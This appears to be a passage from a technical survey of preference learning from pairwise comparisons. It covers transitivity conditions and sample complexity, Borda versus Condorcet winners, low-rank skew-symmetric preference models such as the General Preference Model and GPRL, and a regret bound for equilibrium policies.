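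Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, prove that strong transitivity alone is enough to find an ε-maximum, an item that no other item beats with probability above 1/2 + ε, using on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) comparisons. The exact task of Heckel and colleagues, by contrast, requires a number of comparisons that grows without limit as the top two items draw closer together. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) adds that approximate methods can't replace exact ones unless the learner knows the gaps, since otherwise it can't tell how small to make ε.

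The basic method compares a current champion with each remaining item often enough to distinguish a win probability of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + ε, and replaces the champion when the challenger is clearly better. Under strong transitivity, the best item beats the champion at least as often as any other item does, so if the best item fails to win clearly, the champion is already an ε-maximum. If a better item later replaces the champion, the best item beats the new champion no more often than it beat the old one, so the new champion is also an ε-maximum. A refined version first uses a random sample to find a strong item and discards every item that can't beat it, which removes a factor of log n from the number of comparisons.

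Falahatgar and colleagues tested the basic method on the matrix in which the better item in every pair wins with probability 0.6. Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needed many more comparisons than the other methods as the number of items grew, and Falahatgar and colleagues suggest this may be because the Borda gaps narrow. For 100 items, PLPAC and the champion method each used roughly 57,000 comparisons, but PLPAC returned a wrong item in 20 of 100 runs, while the champion method never did.

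Falahatgar and colleagues show that a full ranking under strong transitivity takes on the order of n² comparisons, even if the ranking only has to avoid placing an item above one that beats it with probability greater than 3/4. In their example, one item always beats one other item, and every other pair is almost evenly matched. The learner has to order that one pair correctly but doesn't know which pair it is. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the results look random until the learner tries the right one. Finding an approximate best item in the same example is trivial, because all but one of the items qualify.

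Adding the stochastic triangle inequality rules out such hidden pairs. If i ranks above j and j above k, i's margin over k (its win probability minus 1/2) can be at most the sum of i's margin over j and j's margin over k. The hidden-pair example violates this, because a margin of 1/2 is larger than the sum of two margins close to zero. According to *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017), Bradley–Terry and the broader Plackett–Luce model satisfy the inequality. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) shows that with both conditions, an approximate ranking takes only on the order of n log n comparisons.

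The 2018 paper also covers the weaker forms of transitivity. For a fixed tolerance and error probability, the two papers together give these orders of growth, some of them up to a logarithm:

| Assumption | Best item | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | n² | n² |
| Moderate transitivity | n | n² |
| Strong transitivity | n | n² |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | n | n log n |
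| None, with items judged by Borda score | n | n log n |

Moderate transitivity is enough to find the best item with few comparisons, although Shah and colleagues showed that it barely helps in estimating the probabilities. An example suggests why weak transitivity is not enough. Suppose each item always beats the one directly below it, and every other pair is nearly even, with the higher item slightly ahead. Every item except the best then has exactly one opponent that clearly beats it. To eliminate an item, the learner has to find that opponent among n − 1 candidates, and it has to do this for a large share of the items. Moderate transitivity rules out this pattern. If the first item always beats the second and the second always beats the third, the first must always beat the third too, so an item that clearly beats the current champion also clearly beats every item the champion clearly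 beat.

The last row of the table assumes nothing and matches the sample complexity achieved under the strongest assumptions, but its guarantee is much weaker because the tolerance applies to average win rates. In the hidden-pair example with 100 items, the item that always wins its special match has a Borda score of about 0.505, and the item it beats has a score of about 0.495. A ranking that may misplace items whose scores differ by less than 0.05 can put the two in either order, even though one always beats the other.

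### Borda winners and Condorcet winners

Under strong transitivity, the best item is the same by average win rate as by head-to-head record, so the choice between the two criteria affects only the number of comparisons needed. Under moderate transitivity, the best item can differ. Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.6, while B beats C with probability 0.9. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher Borda score, 0.65 to A's 0.6, because it beats C, the weakest item, much more often than A does.

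The Borda winner also depends on which other items are on the list. Removing C makes A the winner, though nobody's opinion of A and B has changed. Adding a second item just like C raises B's score to 0.73 and leaves A's at 0.6. Anyone who can add weak items to the list can therefore change the result, and no number of comparisons prevents this, because the true scores themselves change. The Condorcet winner is more stable, since removing other items never changes it and a new item can do so only by beating or tying it.

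A language model's response is usually compared with whatever other responses the model happened to generate. A response that wins on average against one model's output may rank lower when the developer switches to a better model, because it now faces fewer weak opponents. If the opponents in the data resemble the ones that matter in use, the average win rate is a sensible target and takes few comparisons to learn. If the aim is a response that no alternative beats, the learner needs head-to-head results. Without transitivity, such a response may not exist unless the learner can choose at random among several.

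## Low-rank preference matrices that allow cycles

An item's average win rate is easy to learn without a common ranking, but it doesn't show how the item would do against a particular opponent. A learner can predict this for pairs that judges rarely or never compare only by assuming some connection between the results of different pairs. Strong transitivity connects them through an order. A low-rank preference model instead gives each item a few numbers that determine its chances against every opponent, and the resulting preferences can form cycles. The goal is again to estimate the preference matrix P for a fixed list of n items, and the error is the squared error averaged over all entries.

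### Items as points in a plane

Let M(i,j) be the log-odds that item i beats item j, log[P(i,j)/P(j,i)]. Swapping the items changes only the sign, so M is skew-symmetric. Under Bradley–Terry, M(i,j) = s(i) − s(j), where s(i) is the score of item i. In matrix form, M = s1ᵀ − 1sᵀ, where 1 is a column of n ones. Every column of M is a combination of s and 1, so its rank is 2 unless all the scores are equal.

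Rank 2 by itself allows much more than Bradley–Terry. Any skew-symmetric matrix of rank 2 has the form M = xyᵀ − yxᵀ, which gives each item two numbers and makes the log-odds

M(i,j) = x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

Bradley–Terry is the special case in which y can be the all-ones column.

If we plot each item i at the point (x(i), y(i)) and draw an arrow to it from the origin, the absolute value of M(i,j) is the area of the parallelogram that the arrows of i and j form. M(i,j) is positive if the shorter turn from i to j is counterclockwise, so each item is preferred to every item less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Bradley–Terry items all lie on a horizontal line one unit above the origin, so their arrows are within half a turn of one another, and a counterclockwise sweep passes them in order from best to worst. If the points surround the origin, the sweep returns to its first item, and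 preferences can form a cycle.

Three points on a circle can represent the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. Suppose A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, at a distance ρ from the origin. The turn from each item to the one it beats is 120 degrees, so all three log-odds equal ρ² sin 120°, or 0.866ρ². A probability of 0.7 has log-odds of log(7/3) = 0.847, so the points reproduce the cycle exactly when ρ² = 0.847/0.866, or about 0.98. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 0.5 for all three pairs.

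Three items are too few to test the model, because every skew-symmetric matrix with three rows has rank 2 or 0. The assumption starts to restrict the probabilities when there is a fourth item, D. The arrows of A, B and C sum to zero, so D's log-odds against them must also sum to zero, and its odds must multiply to 1. If D beats A with odds of 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.8) and B with odds of 3 to 2 (0.6), its odds against C must be 1 to 6, a probability of 1/7. The learner can predict this probability without seeing D play C, even though the items have no ranking. Low rank can replace transitivity because both let the learner use comparisons of some pairs to learn about others.

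The same calculation shows that at rank 2 no item can beat all three members of a cycle, since its three odds would then multiply to more than 1. An item that does so requires a rank of at least 4, because the rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even. In a matrix of rank 2k, each item has a position in each of k planes, and each entry is the sum of the k areas. At rank 4, one plane can hold Bradley–Terry scores and the other a cycle. A matrix of rank 2k has k(2n − 2k − 1) free parameters. For 100 items, that is 197 at rank 2 and 390 at rank 4, compared with 99 for Bradley–Terry and 4,950 with no structure.

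### Models with a fixed rank

In 2016 Chen and Joachims proposed the blade-chest model for games and sports, which gives each player two lists of K numbers, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. In one version, the log-odds that i beats j are the inner product of i's blade with j's chest, minus the inner product of j's blade with i's chest. With K = 1 this is the single-plane formula, and larger K gives ranks up to 2K. Fitting the model means searching directly for the two lists, which is a non-convex problem. Many lists give the same probabilities, since any transformation of a plane that preserves areas leaves M unchanged. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, point out that the search isn't guaranteed to converge and that Chen and Joachims prove no error bound for the result.

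The first sample-complexity results for low-rank preferences were about rankings. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *When can we rank well from comparisons …?*, looked for conditions on P that allow a learner to find a good ranking from only about n log n of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, chosen at random in advance. Earlier researchers had shown that Bradley–Terry was sufficient. Rajkumar and Agarwal showed that it is also sufficient for P to have low rank after the learner applies the inverse of some link function to it. They filled in the missing pairs using matrix completion, which recovers a low-rank matrix from some of its entries.

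Niranjan and Rajkumar (2017), in *Inductive Pairwise Ranking*, add known features of the items, such as a car's engine type. The log-odds are then a function of the two items' feature vectors, an approach that also suits language-model responses. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the share of wins in each compared pair and convert it to log-odds.
2. Find a low-rank matrix, built from the features, that fits these log-odds.
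3. Use it to predict the winner of every pair.
4. Rank the items by the number of opponents each should beat.

For rank r, Niranjan and Rajkumar report that the method without features needs on the order of nr log n pairs, each compared about r log n times. With d features, they need on the order of d² log n pairs. Ignoring constants, 1,000 items would require about 14,000 pairs at rank 2 without features and about 2,800 pairs with 20 features. Features also let the learner rank items that no one has compared.

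The theorem for the method with features assumes that P has no cycles, although the model allows them, because the goal is a ranking that disagrees with few pairs. The number of pairs it requires also grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest absolute log-odds of any pair. With Bradley–Terry scores in a fixed range, the two closest of n items differ by at most the range divided by n − 1, so 1/Δ⁴ grows at least as fast as n⁴, which is faster than the total number of pairs. The bound is probably loose here, since a ranking can misplace a few near-ties and still agree with most pairs, but the theorem gives a logarithmic count only if no pair is close to even. In simulations with 500 items, the method with features beat the one without in every setting. The tests on real data used only ten kinds of sushi and ten cars.

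### Limiting the nuclear norm

Lee and Chen estimate the whole matrix P without assuming a ranking. Searching over matrices of fixed rank (a fixed number of nonzero singular values) is difficult, so they instead limit the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. A matrix can satisfy this limit with only a few large singular values, or with a few large ones and many small ones. Lee and Chen consider the second case more realistic, because a few strong factors and many weak ones may influence a contest.

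The constraint limits the nuclear norm of M to at most Cn, where C measures the complexity of the preferences. If the typical size of the log-odds is u and the rank is 2k, then C = u√(2k) is always large enough. Three equal groups of items in a cycle, where each group beats the next with probability 0.7, require C = 0.98. For a Bradley–Terry matrix, C is twice the standard deviation of the scores, so large differences in strength increase the required C, just as cycles do.

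Lee and Chen's estimator is the skew-symmetric matrix that maximises the likelihood of the outcomes under this constraint. The set of allowed matrices is convex, unlike the set of matrices of a given rank, and the logistic log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is global. The algorithm repeatedly moves M in the direction that raises the likelihood. If the nuclear norm then exceeds Cn, the algorithm subtracts the same amount from every singular value, setting any that would become negative to zero, so that their sum is Cn. The result is still skew-symmetric because the singular values of a skew-symmetric matrix come in equal pairs.

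Suppose that the judges compare each pair with a probability of about p, which must be at least of order log n/n so that the comparisons connect all the items. Each pair can meet a fixed maximum number of times. Lee and Chen prove that, with high probability, the mean squared error of the estimated preference probabilities is at most of order

C/√(np).

Each item faces roughly np opponents, so halving the mean squared error requires four times as many opponents per item.

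### Where the rate comes from

A wrong matrix has a lower expected log-likelihood than the true one, and the shortfall per comparison is at least a constant times the squared error in the probabilities. The proof compares this shortfall with the random variation in the outcomes, because the estimator can choose a wrong matrix only if that variation makes up for the shortfall.

A matrix M can fit the data better by chance only to the extent that it correlates with the noise. This correlation, measured by the sum of the products of their entries, is at most the nuclear norm of M times the largest singular value of the noise matrix. Noise with about np entries in each row has a largest singular value of order √(np), so the total gain in fit is at most of order Cn√(np). Dividing by the number of comparisons, which is of order pn², bounds the average gain per comparison at order C/√(np). *1-Bit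 Matrix Completion* (2012) introduced this argument for yes-or-no data such as film ratings. Lee and Chen had to adapt it because each outcome in a preference matrix determines two entries, P(i,j) and P(j,i).

The bound has no curvature constant κ, which dominated the benchmark when some pairs were lopsided. It avoids κ because it measures errors in probabilities, not in rewards as the earlier bounds did. A large error in log-odds may barely change a probability. For example, mistaking log-odds of 5 for 10 changes it by less than 0.01.

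Lee and Chen also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor over the whole class when C is between about 3.5 and a multiple of √n. They prove this by constructing a large set of matrices that cannot be distinguished using the data. To build each matrix, they fill a block of B rows with random entries of equal magnitude, stack copies of the block until they have n rows, and subtract the transpose. A larger B gives more distinct matrices but requires smaller entries. The matrices are hardest to estimate when B is of order C√(np), so their rank grows with the amount of data.

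### What exact low rank would give

When every pair is compared, the rate is C/√n, far slower than the 1/n possible under Bradley–Terry. With 1,000 items and C = 1, ignoring constants, the typical error in a probability is 18 percentage points instead of 3. But the class contains far more than low-rank matrices with cycles, including nearly all strongly transitive matrices if no probability is close to 0 or 1 and C can grow like log n. This follows from the same grouping of items into bands used earlier to explain singular value thresholding.

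Most of this added sample complexity comes from allowing many small singular values. A learner who knows that the rank is exactly 2k chooses among far fewer matrices, with the logarithm of their number of order kn log n. The counting argument for least squares then gives a mean squared error of order k/n at full observation, up to logarithms. For fixed k this matches the Bradley–Terry rate, which is consistent with the 197 free numbers for 100 items.

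Research on general binary matrices supports this conclusion. Bhaskar and Javanmard (2015), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint*, maximise the likelihood under a limit on the rank and on the size of the entries. When the share of observed entries stays fixed, their error bound falls faster as the matrix grows than earlier bounds for convex methods. Their problem isn't convex, but their algorithm includes a check that can certify a global optimum. Faster rates may not require giving up convexity. *Probabilistic low-rank matrix completion on finite alphabets* (2014) keeps the nuclear norm as a penalty on the likelihood and, given a known bound on the entries, also proves faster rates than earlier work on binary data. These results don't cover skew-symmetric matrices directly.

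With m comparisons in total, Lee and Chen's error is of order C√(n/m). For 1,000 items, the numbers of comparisons needed are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Typical error in a probability | Bradley–Terry | Exact rank 2, best possible method | Nuclear-norm limit, C = 1 | Every pair separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 10 million | 100 billion | 10 billion |

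Halving the typical error takes 16 times as many comparisons under the nuclear-norm bound and four times as many in the other columns. In the second row, averaging the outcomes of each pair has a better guarantee. Such accuracy requires comparing every pair many times. Lee and Chen extend their upper bound to that case but leave open whether it is optimal there.

Lee and Chen prove their own bound for matrices of exactly low rank. If all the nonzero singular values are of order n and p is at least of order log n/n^(1/3), a second fitting step makes the largest error in any single probability at most of order n^(−1/4)p^(−3/4). With every pair observed and 1,000 items, this rate is again about 0.18, but it now applies to the worst pair instead of the typical one. They expect that using the low rank better in the first step would improve the rate.

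This second result also lets the learner rank any subset of items by their average win rate within the subset, even if some pairs in it were never compared. A tournament organiser could use it to find the strongest players in a given draw. For ranking the whole list, counting wins is simpler and has a better guarantee. With 1,000 items and full observation, counting wins can separate the top group when the gap in average win rate is around 0.08, while the low-rank method needs a gap of around 0.36. Both figures ignore unknown constants.

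### Replacing the logistic link

Lee and Chen remark that other links, such as Thurstone's normal link, can easily replace the logistic link in their method and theory. The learner applies the inverse of the chosen link to P instead of taking log-odds, and the resulting matrix is still skew-symmetric. If P was generated from score differences through that link, the matrix has rank 2. With the wrong link, the rank is generally higher, although a nuclear-norm limit can accommodate some extra small singular values.

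The logistic link makes one step of the proof easier. Changing the log-odds by t changes the log-likelihood of an outcome by at most t, however lopsided the pair, so the theorem holds without a bound on the entries of M. Under the normal link, the log-likelihood of a win by the weaker item gets steeper as the score difference grows, with a slope of about 5.2 at a difference of 5. The same argument then works only with a limit on the largest entry, and the constant in the error bound grows with that limit, but the dependence on n and p stays the same.

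### StarCraft and tennis

Lee and Chen compared their estimator with Bradley–Terry on records of men's professional tennis matches from 2000 to 2018 and of professional matches in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players choose among many kinds of combat unit. They held out 30% of the matches for testing and used another 20% to choose C.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in training data | 1,958 | 723 |
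| Share of pairs that met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Chosen C | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, low-rank model | 0.766 | 0.652 |
| Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | 0.713 | 0.658 |

The low-rank model made about 18% fewer wrong predictions than Bradley–Terry on StarCraft II, while Bradley–Terry did slightly better on tennis. In each case, the model that predicted better also assigned a higher likelihood to the test matches. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft strategies can counter one another in a cycle, whereas tennis professionals have to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit a weakness. They attribute Bradley–Terry's small lead in tennis to the model having fewer parameters to estimate.

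The nuclear-norm limit may also have contributed to the tennis result. A Bradley–Terry matrix satisfies the limit at C = 0.43 only if the standard deviation of its scores is at most 0.215. A player two standard deviations above average would then beat one two standard deviations below only 70% of the time. The limit therefore shrinks real differences in strength along with any cycles. Leaving the scores unconstrained and limiting only the rest of the matrix would avoid this.

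The improvement on StarCraft II is good evidence that the low-rank model predicts these matches better than one score per player does, but cycles aren't the only possible reason. The chosen limit also shrinks estimates for players with few matches, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit doesn't do. Players' strengths change over the years, and Lee and Chen acknowledge that their model ignores time. If a player improves after facing one rival and before facing another, the pooled results can look cyclic even if the players had a clear ranking at every moment.

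The theory gives little support at this sample size either. The average StarCraft player in the training data met about 37 opponents, so C/√(np) is about 0.49. Predicting 0.5 for every pair gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound guarantees no improvement on this unless its unknown constant is well below 1.

Lee and Chen also report that 70% of triplets of StarCraft players violate transitivity. They count a violation whenever a player is at least as likely to beat the stronger of two others as to beat the weaker. This violates strong transitivity, which can happen without a cycle. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) gives an example in which i beats j and j beats k, each with probability 0.9, but i beats k with probability only 0.6. This triplet counts as a violation even though the ranking is clear. The count also includes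 triplets in which a player's two win probabilities differ in the wrong direction by only 0.001.

The 70% is also hard to interpret because it comes from the fitted matrix. The count covers all 1.25 billion triplets, and in nearly all of them at least one pair never met, so that pair's result is an estimate from the model. If every pair's log-odds were an independent random number with the same symmetric distribution, 75% of triplets would violate strong transitivity, including the 25% that would be cycles. A figure near 70% could therefore reflect noise in the estimates as well as real structure. To test this, one could simulate matches on the same schedule from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, which allows no violations, then fit the low-rank model to them and count the violations. Lee and Chen report no such test.

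Lee and Chen's simulations are weaker evidence about real data, but in them the method works as the theory predicts. With 500 to 2,000 items and ranks from 2 to 20, the low-rank estimator had a lower error than Bradley–Terry in every setting, and its error fell as n grew while Bradley–Terry's barely changed. The simulated matrices had no common ranking for Bradley–Terry to recover, and Lee and Chen gave their estimator the correct value of C.

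### Low-rank scores for many users

Researchers also use "low rank" for models in which each person has a consistent set of scores. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) study recommendations for many users. User u gives item i a score X(u,i) and prefers i to j with probability σ(X(u,i) − X(u,j)), so Bradley–Terry holds for each user. Park and colleagues assume that the table of scores, with one row per user and one column per item, has low rank r because everyone judges the items by the same few qualities but weights them differently.

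The learner can then use one user's comparisons to help predict another's preferences. With N users and n items, Park and colleagues show that about r(1 + n/N) log²(N + n) comparisons per user are enough, and that no method can succeed with fewer than about r(1 + n/N). If there are at least as many users as items, the sufficient number per user grows only as r log²(N + n). Fitting each user separately would require a number roughly proportional to n. Like Lee and Chen, Park and colleagues limit a nuclear norm to get a convex problem, but they use the norm of the score table. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses a similar structure to rank language models on many tasks, with tasks in place of users.

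No individual user has cyclic preferences in this model, but pooling the users can still produce a cycle, as pooling consistent judges did in the first section. If three users give items A, B and C the scores (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), the table of scores has rank 2, and the pooled preferences form a cycle in which each item is preferred to the next with probability 0.53. Someone who wants to personalise recommendations can learn each user's scores if the data record who made each comparison. Without that record, the learner can observe only the cycle and would have to model the pooled matrix directly.

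### Low-rank errors

In a third kind of model, the items have scores and the low-rank matrix describes how the judge's errors are correlated. Ghoshal and Saha (2022), in *Exploiting Correlation to Achieve Faster Learning Rates in Low-Rank Preference Bandits*, give the example of a diner who likes tiramisu and so probably likes similar desserts. The judge perceives each item's score plus an error, as in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, but similar items have similar errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the higher-scoring item in any pair still wins more than half the time, so there are no cycles. The goal is to find an item whose score is within ε of the best.

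Low rank alone can make this target impossible to identify from choices. If the errors are normal and have rank 2, each item corresponds to a direction in a plane. When the scores are nearly equal, the judge draws a random direction and picks the item whose direction is closest to it. An item with a close neighbour on each side then rarely wins, even if its score is slightly higher than theirs. Ghoshal and Saha construct cases in which the item with the highest score isn't the one that wins most often when all the items compete at once.

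Ghoshal and Saha assume that the items fall into r blocks, with identical errors inside a block and independent errors across blocks. A learner who can ask a judge to pick the best of three or more items then needs on the order of (r/ε²) log(n/δ) choices, compared with n/ε² if all errors were independent. They also prove that a learner limited to pairwise comparisons still needs on the order of n/ε² of them, however few blocks there are.

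A simple case shows why a third item helps. Suppose all items except the best have equal scores and share one error, while the best item scores ε higher and has an independent error. In pairs, the best item wins slightly more than half the time, and every other pair is a tie that the judge breaks at random. Independent errors would give the same results, so the learner has to search for a tiny advantage among n items. In a group of three, the best item wins about half the time because the other two tie with each other and split the remaining wins. In a group without it, each item wins a third of the time. The learner needs few choices to detect this difference, even when ε is very small.

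## Low-rank preferences over language-model responses

A low-rank preference matrix gives each item on a fixed list its own small set of numbers. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, and annotators will see almost none of them, so a learner has to compute these numbers from the text. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to do this and call it the General Preference Model, but they don't analyse how many comparisons it needs. Lee and colleagues, whose conditions on the link function came up in the benchmark, analyse how many comparisons a linear version of the model needs to learn a policy that no opponent can beat by much.

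### One vector per response

For a given prompt x, the network turns each response y into 2k numbers, which give it a point (a_l(y), b_l(y)) in each of k planes. The log-odds that y beats y′ are proportional to the score

s(y,y′) = Σ λ_l(x) [a_l(y) b_l(y′) − b_l(y) a_l(y′)],

where the sum runs over the planes. Each bracket is a signed parallelogram area, as it was for a fixed list of items, so swapping the responses changes the sign of the score and preferences can form cycles. The weights λ_l(x) are never negative and depend only on the prompt. The network itself is an ordinary language model with two small added output layers, one for the weights and one for the points. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a multiple of s in place of the reward difference.

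With one plane and b fixed at a constant, this is the Bradley–Terry model with reward a. Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length one to keep training stable. With a single plane, all responses then lie on a circle, and the score for two responses is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. This approximates Bradley–Terry only when all the responses lie on a short arc. Adding a second plane allows an exact match for bounded rewards, because entries in that plane can bring each vector to length one without changing the score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a follow-up, states that the model represents cycles when the vectors have more than two entries, but two are enough, as the earlier example of three points on a circle shows.

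Comparing K responses takes K runs of the network. Each run produces the vector for one response, and scoring each pair then takes a few multiplications. The usual alternative for cyclic preferences is a network that reads both responses together, which needs a run for every pair, or 4,950 runs instead of 100 for 100 responses. Its answer can also depend on which response comes first. Zhang and colleagues describe the vector method as having "linear query complexity", where a query is a run of the network rather than a question to an annotator.

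### What expressiveness does and doesn't promise

Zhang and colleagues prove that their model, with vectors of 2n entries, can represent any preferences among n responses as long as no probability is 0 or 1. The proof uses the matrix of log-odds, M, and one plane per response, with all weights equal to 1. In plane l, response i has coordinates a_l(i) = M(i,l)/2 and b_l(i) = 1 if l = i, or 0 otherwise. The score of i against j is then M(i,j)/2 − M(j,i)/2, which equals M(i,j) because M is skew-symmetric. A second construction, based on the eigenvectors of M, needs only n entries when n is even, so vectors with eight entries can fit any such preferences among eight responses, leaving aside the scaling to length one.

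The theorem's construction copies the log-odds into the vectors, so it requires knowing all the log-odds first. The theorem is therefore not a sample-complexity result, since it doesn't show that a learner can find good vectors from a few comparisons. It also doesn't show that a trained network will place new responses correctly. As with a fixed list, the model can predict one pair from the others only when it has few planes relative to the number of responses, and a model with so few planes can't fit every matrix.

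### Results against Bradley–Terry reward models

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that asks which of two responses to a prompt is better. The average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | 1 plane | 2 planes | 3 planes | 4 planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
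| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

The improvement is large for the small base model and slight for the larger one, and a single plane provides most of it in both cases. The improvement can't come from cycles among the test responses, because one score per response is enough to rank any single pair correctly. The design of the output layers may matter as much as the planes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the length scaling, the prompt-dependent weights or both, the larger model's accuracy varied between 90.2% and 91.6%, and some versions did worse than Bradley–Terry.

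A second test used cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following, and created cycles by judging different pairs on different qualities. The General Preference Model got every pair right, while Bradley–Terry got between 50.0% and 62.9%. A model with one score per response can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 62.9% is close to the maximum, although Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. The datasets had only 216 to 363 instances each, and the models trained on them for 50 passes before predicting other pairs from the same data. The test therefore shows that the network can fit cycles, but not how often annotators produce them or how much data the network needs to learn them.

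The third test was whether the General Preference Model leads to better policies. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each kind of reward model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges the responses against its own. They used two training methods, two sizes of reward model and three rounds of training, which gave 12 comparisons. The General Preference Model led to a higher win rate in all 12. But its policies usually produced longer responses, and the judge is biased towards long answers. Bradley–Terry was ahead in 10 of the 12 comparisons on the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this bias.

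One of these methods, General Preference Optimisation, also has a different target from the von Neumann winner. It raises the probability of responses with a high average score s, and Zhang and colleagues show that its average policy approaches the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are these scores rather than win probabilities. Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The von Neumann winner chooses C with probability 0.71. The equilibrium for log-odds chooses C with probability 0.85, because log-odds give much more weight to the lopsided pair, A and B, and it therefore wins only 45% of the time against B.

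### Keeping the planes separate in training

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a trained General Preference Model with three planes as a fixed source of rewards. Their method, GPRL, updates the policy as follows:

1. Sample eight responses to a prompt.
2. In each plane, compute each response's average area against the other seven.
3. Rescale these averages to have mean 0 and variance 1 within each plane.
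4. Add up the rescaled values, using the prompt's weights λ_l(x).
5. Make responses with a positive total more likely and those with a negative total less likely.

The rescaling is meant to stop the policy from improving in one plane, such as one that rewards long answers, at the expense of the others. A monitor also tracks each plane's share of the variation between responses. If the shares move too far from their initial values, the monitor lowers the dominant plane's weight and increases the penalty for departing from the reference model.

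With reward models of 8 billion parameters, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. GRPO, a standard method that samples groups of responses in the same way, reached 41.9% with a Bradley–Terry reward, and its responses were longer. GPRL changes both the reward model and how training uses it, so either change could explain the improvement. But in the same results, the two methods that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse on this measure with the General Preference Model than with Bradley–Terry, at both sizes of reward model. The improvement therefore probably comes from treating the planes separately rather than from representing cycles.

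The rescaling also makes the target policy harder to define. The rescaled total no longer gives the log-odds that one response beats another, so a response that loses on average can still get a positive total if it does well in a plane where the responses barely differ. Any sample-complexity result for GPRL would first need a definition of the target policy.

### A linear version with a definite target

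Lee and colleagues make the problem tractable by fixing the features. Let φ(x,y) be a known vector of d features with length at most 1. Their generalised bilinear preference model gives y a probability of

F(φ(x,y)ᵀ Θ φ(x,y′))

of beating y′, where F is a known link function and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix of rank at most 2r. This is a General Preference Model with r planes in which the learner trains only a linear output layer, without the length scaling or prompt-dependent weights. If one of the features is constant, it also includes the linear Bradley–Terry reward as a special case of rank 2.

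The formula for the number of unknowns is the same as for a fixed list, with the number of features in place of the number of items. With 100 features, a rank-2 model has 197 unknowns, while a linear reward has 100. The rank-2 model therefore seems able to learn cycles from relatively few comparisons, since it has only about twice as many unknowns.

The target is an equilibrium policy. Two players each choose a policy, and J(π,π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, averaged over prompts. The first player tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

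J_η(π,π′) = J(π,π′) − ψ(π)/η + ψ(π′)/η.

Here ψ is a regularisation penalty, such as the KL divergence from the reference model, and a larger η weakens it. The loss of a policy π is 1/2 minus its value of J_η against the opponent that does best against it. Only the equilibrium policy has zero loss. This policy approaches a von Neumann winner as η grows, but stays close to the reference model when η is small.

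In each round, the learner draws one response from each player's policy, and an annotator compares them. The regret after T rounds is the sum of the losses of the first player's policies only, so the learner can explore with the second player's policies without adding to the regret. This definition makes sense if only the first player's policy will be deployed, but not if users see both responses. A regret bound also gives a sample complexity, because the average of the first player's T policies has a loss of at most the regret divided by T.

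### Why the loss is quadratic in the estimation error

Suppose the learner has a skew-symmetric estimate Θ̂ and plays the equilibrium policy π̂ of the estimated game, which Lee and colleagues call the greedy policy. An opponent can exploit an error in Θ̂ only by moving away from π̂. The regulariser penalises large moves, so the size of the opponent's best move is roughly proportional to the error. Its gain is roughly the product of the two, and so scales with the squared error.

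To make this precise, let E = Θ − Θ̂ be the estimation error, π̃ the opponent's best policy against π̂ in the true game, and X the resulting loss. The argument is simplest for the linear link F(t) = 1/2 + t and the KL divergence:

1. **Bound the loss by a prediction error.** Since Θ̂ is skew-symmetric, the estimated game is also symmetric, and π̂ gets at least 1/2 in it against any opponent. In the true game, it gets 1/2 − X against π̃. The penalties are the same in both games, so X is at most the error in the predicted probability that π̂ beats π̃.
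2. **Use skew-symmetry.** Every policy ties with itself in both games, so the prediction error would be zero if π̃ were equal to π̂. It is therefore at most eD, where e is the root-mean-square length of Eφ over the responses of π̂. D is the distance between the two policies, meaning the sum of the absolute differences between their response probabilities (as a root mean square over prompts).
3. **Use strong convexity.** The opponent minimises a linear function plus ψ/η. A strongly convex regulariser curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic, so the opponent's objective at π̂ is at least D²/(2η) higher than at its minimum, π̃. That difference is exactly X, so X ≥ D²/(2η), or D ≤ √(2ηX). (The lemma as printed has D in place of D², but the proof gives D².)
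4. **Combine the bounds.** It follows that X ≤ eD ≤ e√(2ηX), and therefore X ≤ 2ηe².

Halving the estimation error thus divides the bound on the loss by four. Without a regulariser, step 3 can't be used, so the distance D can be as large as 2 and the bound is only X ≤ 2e.

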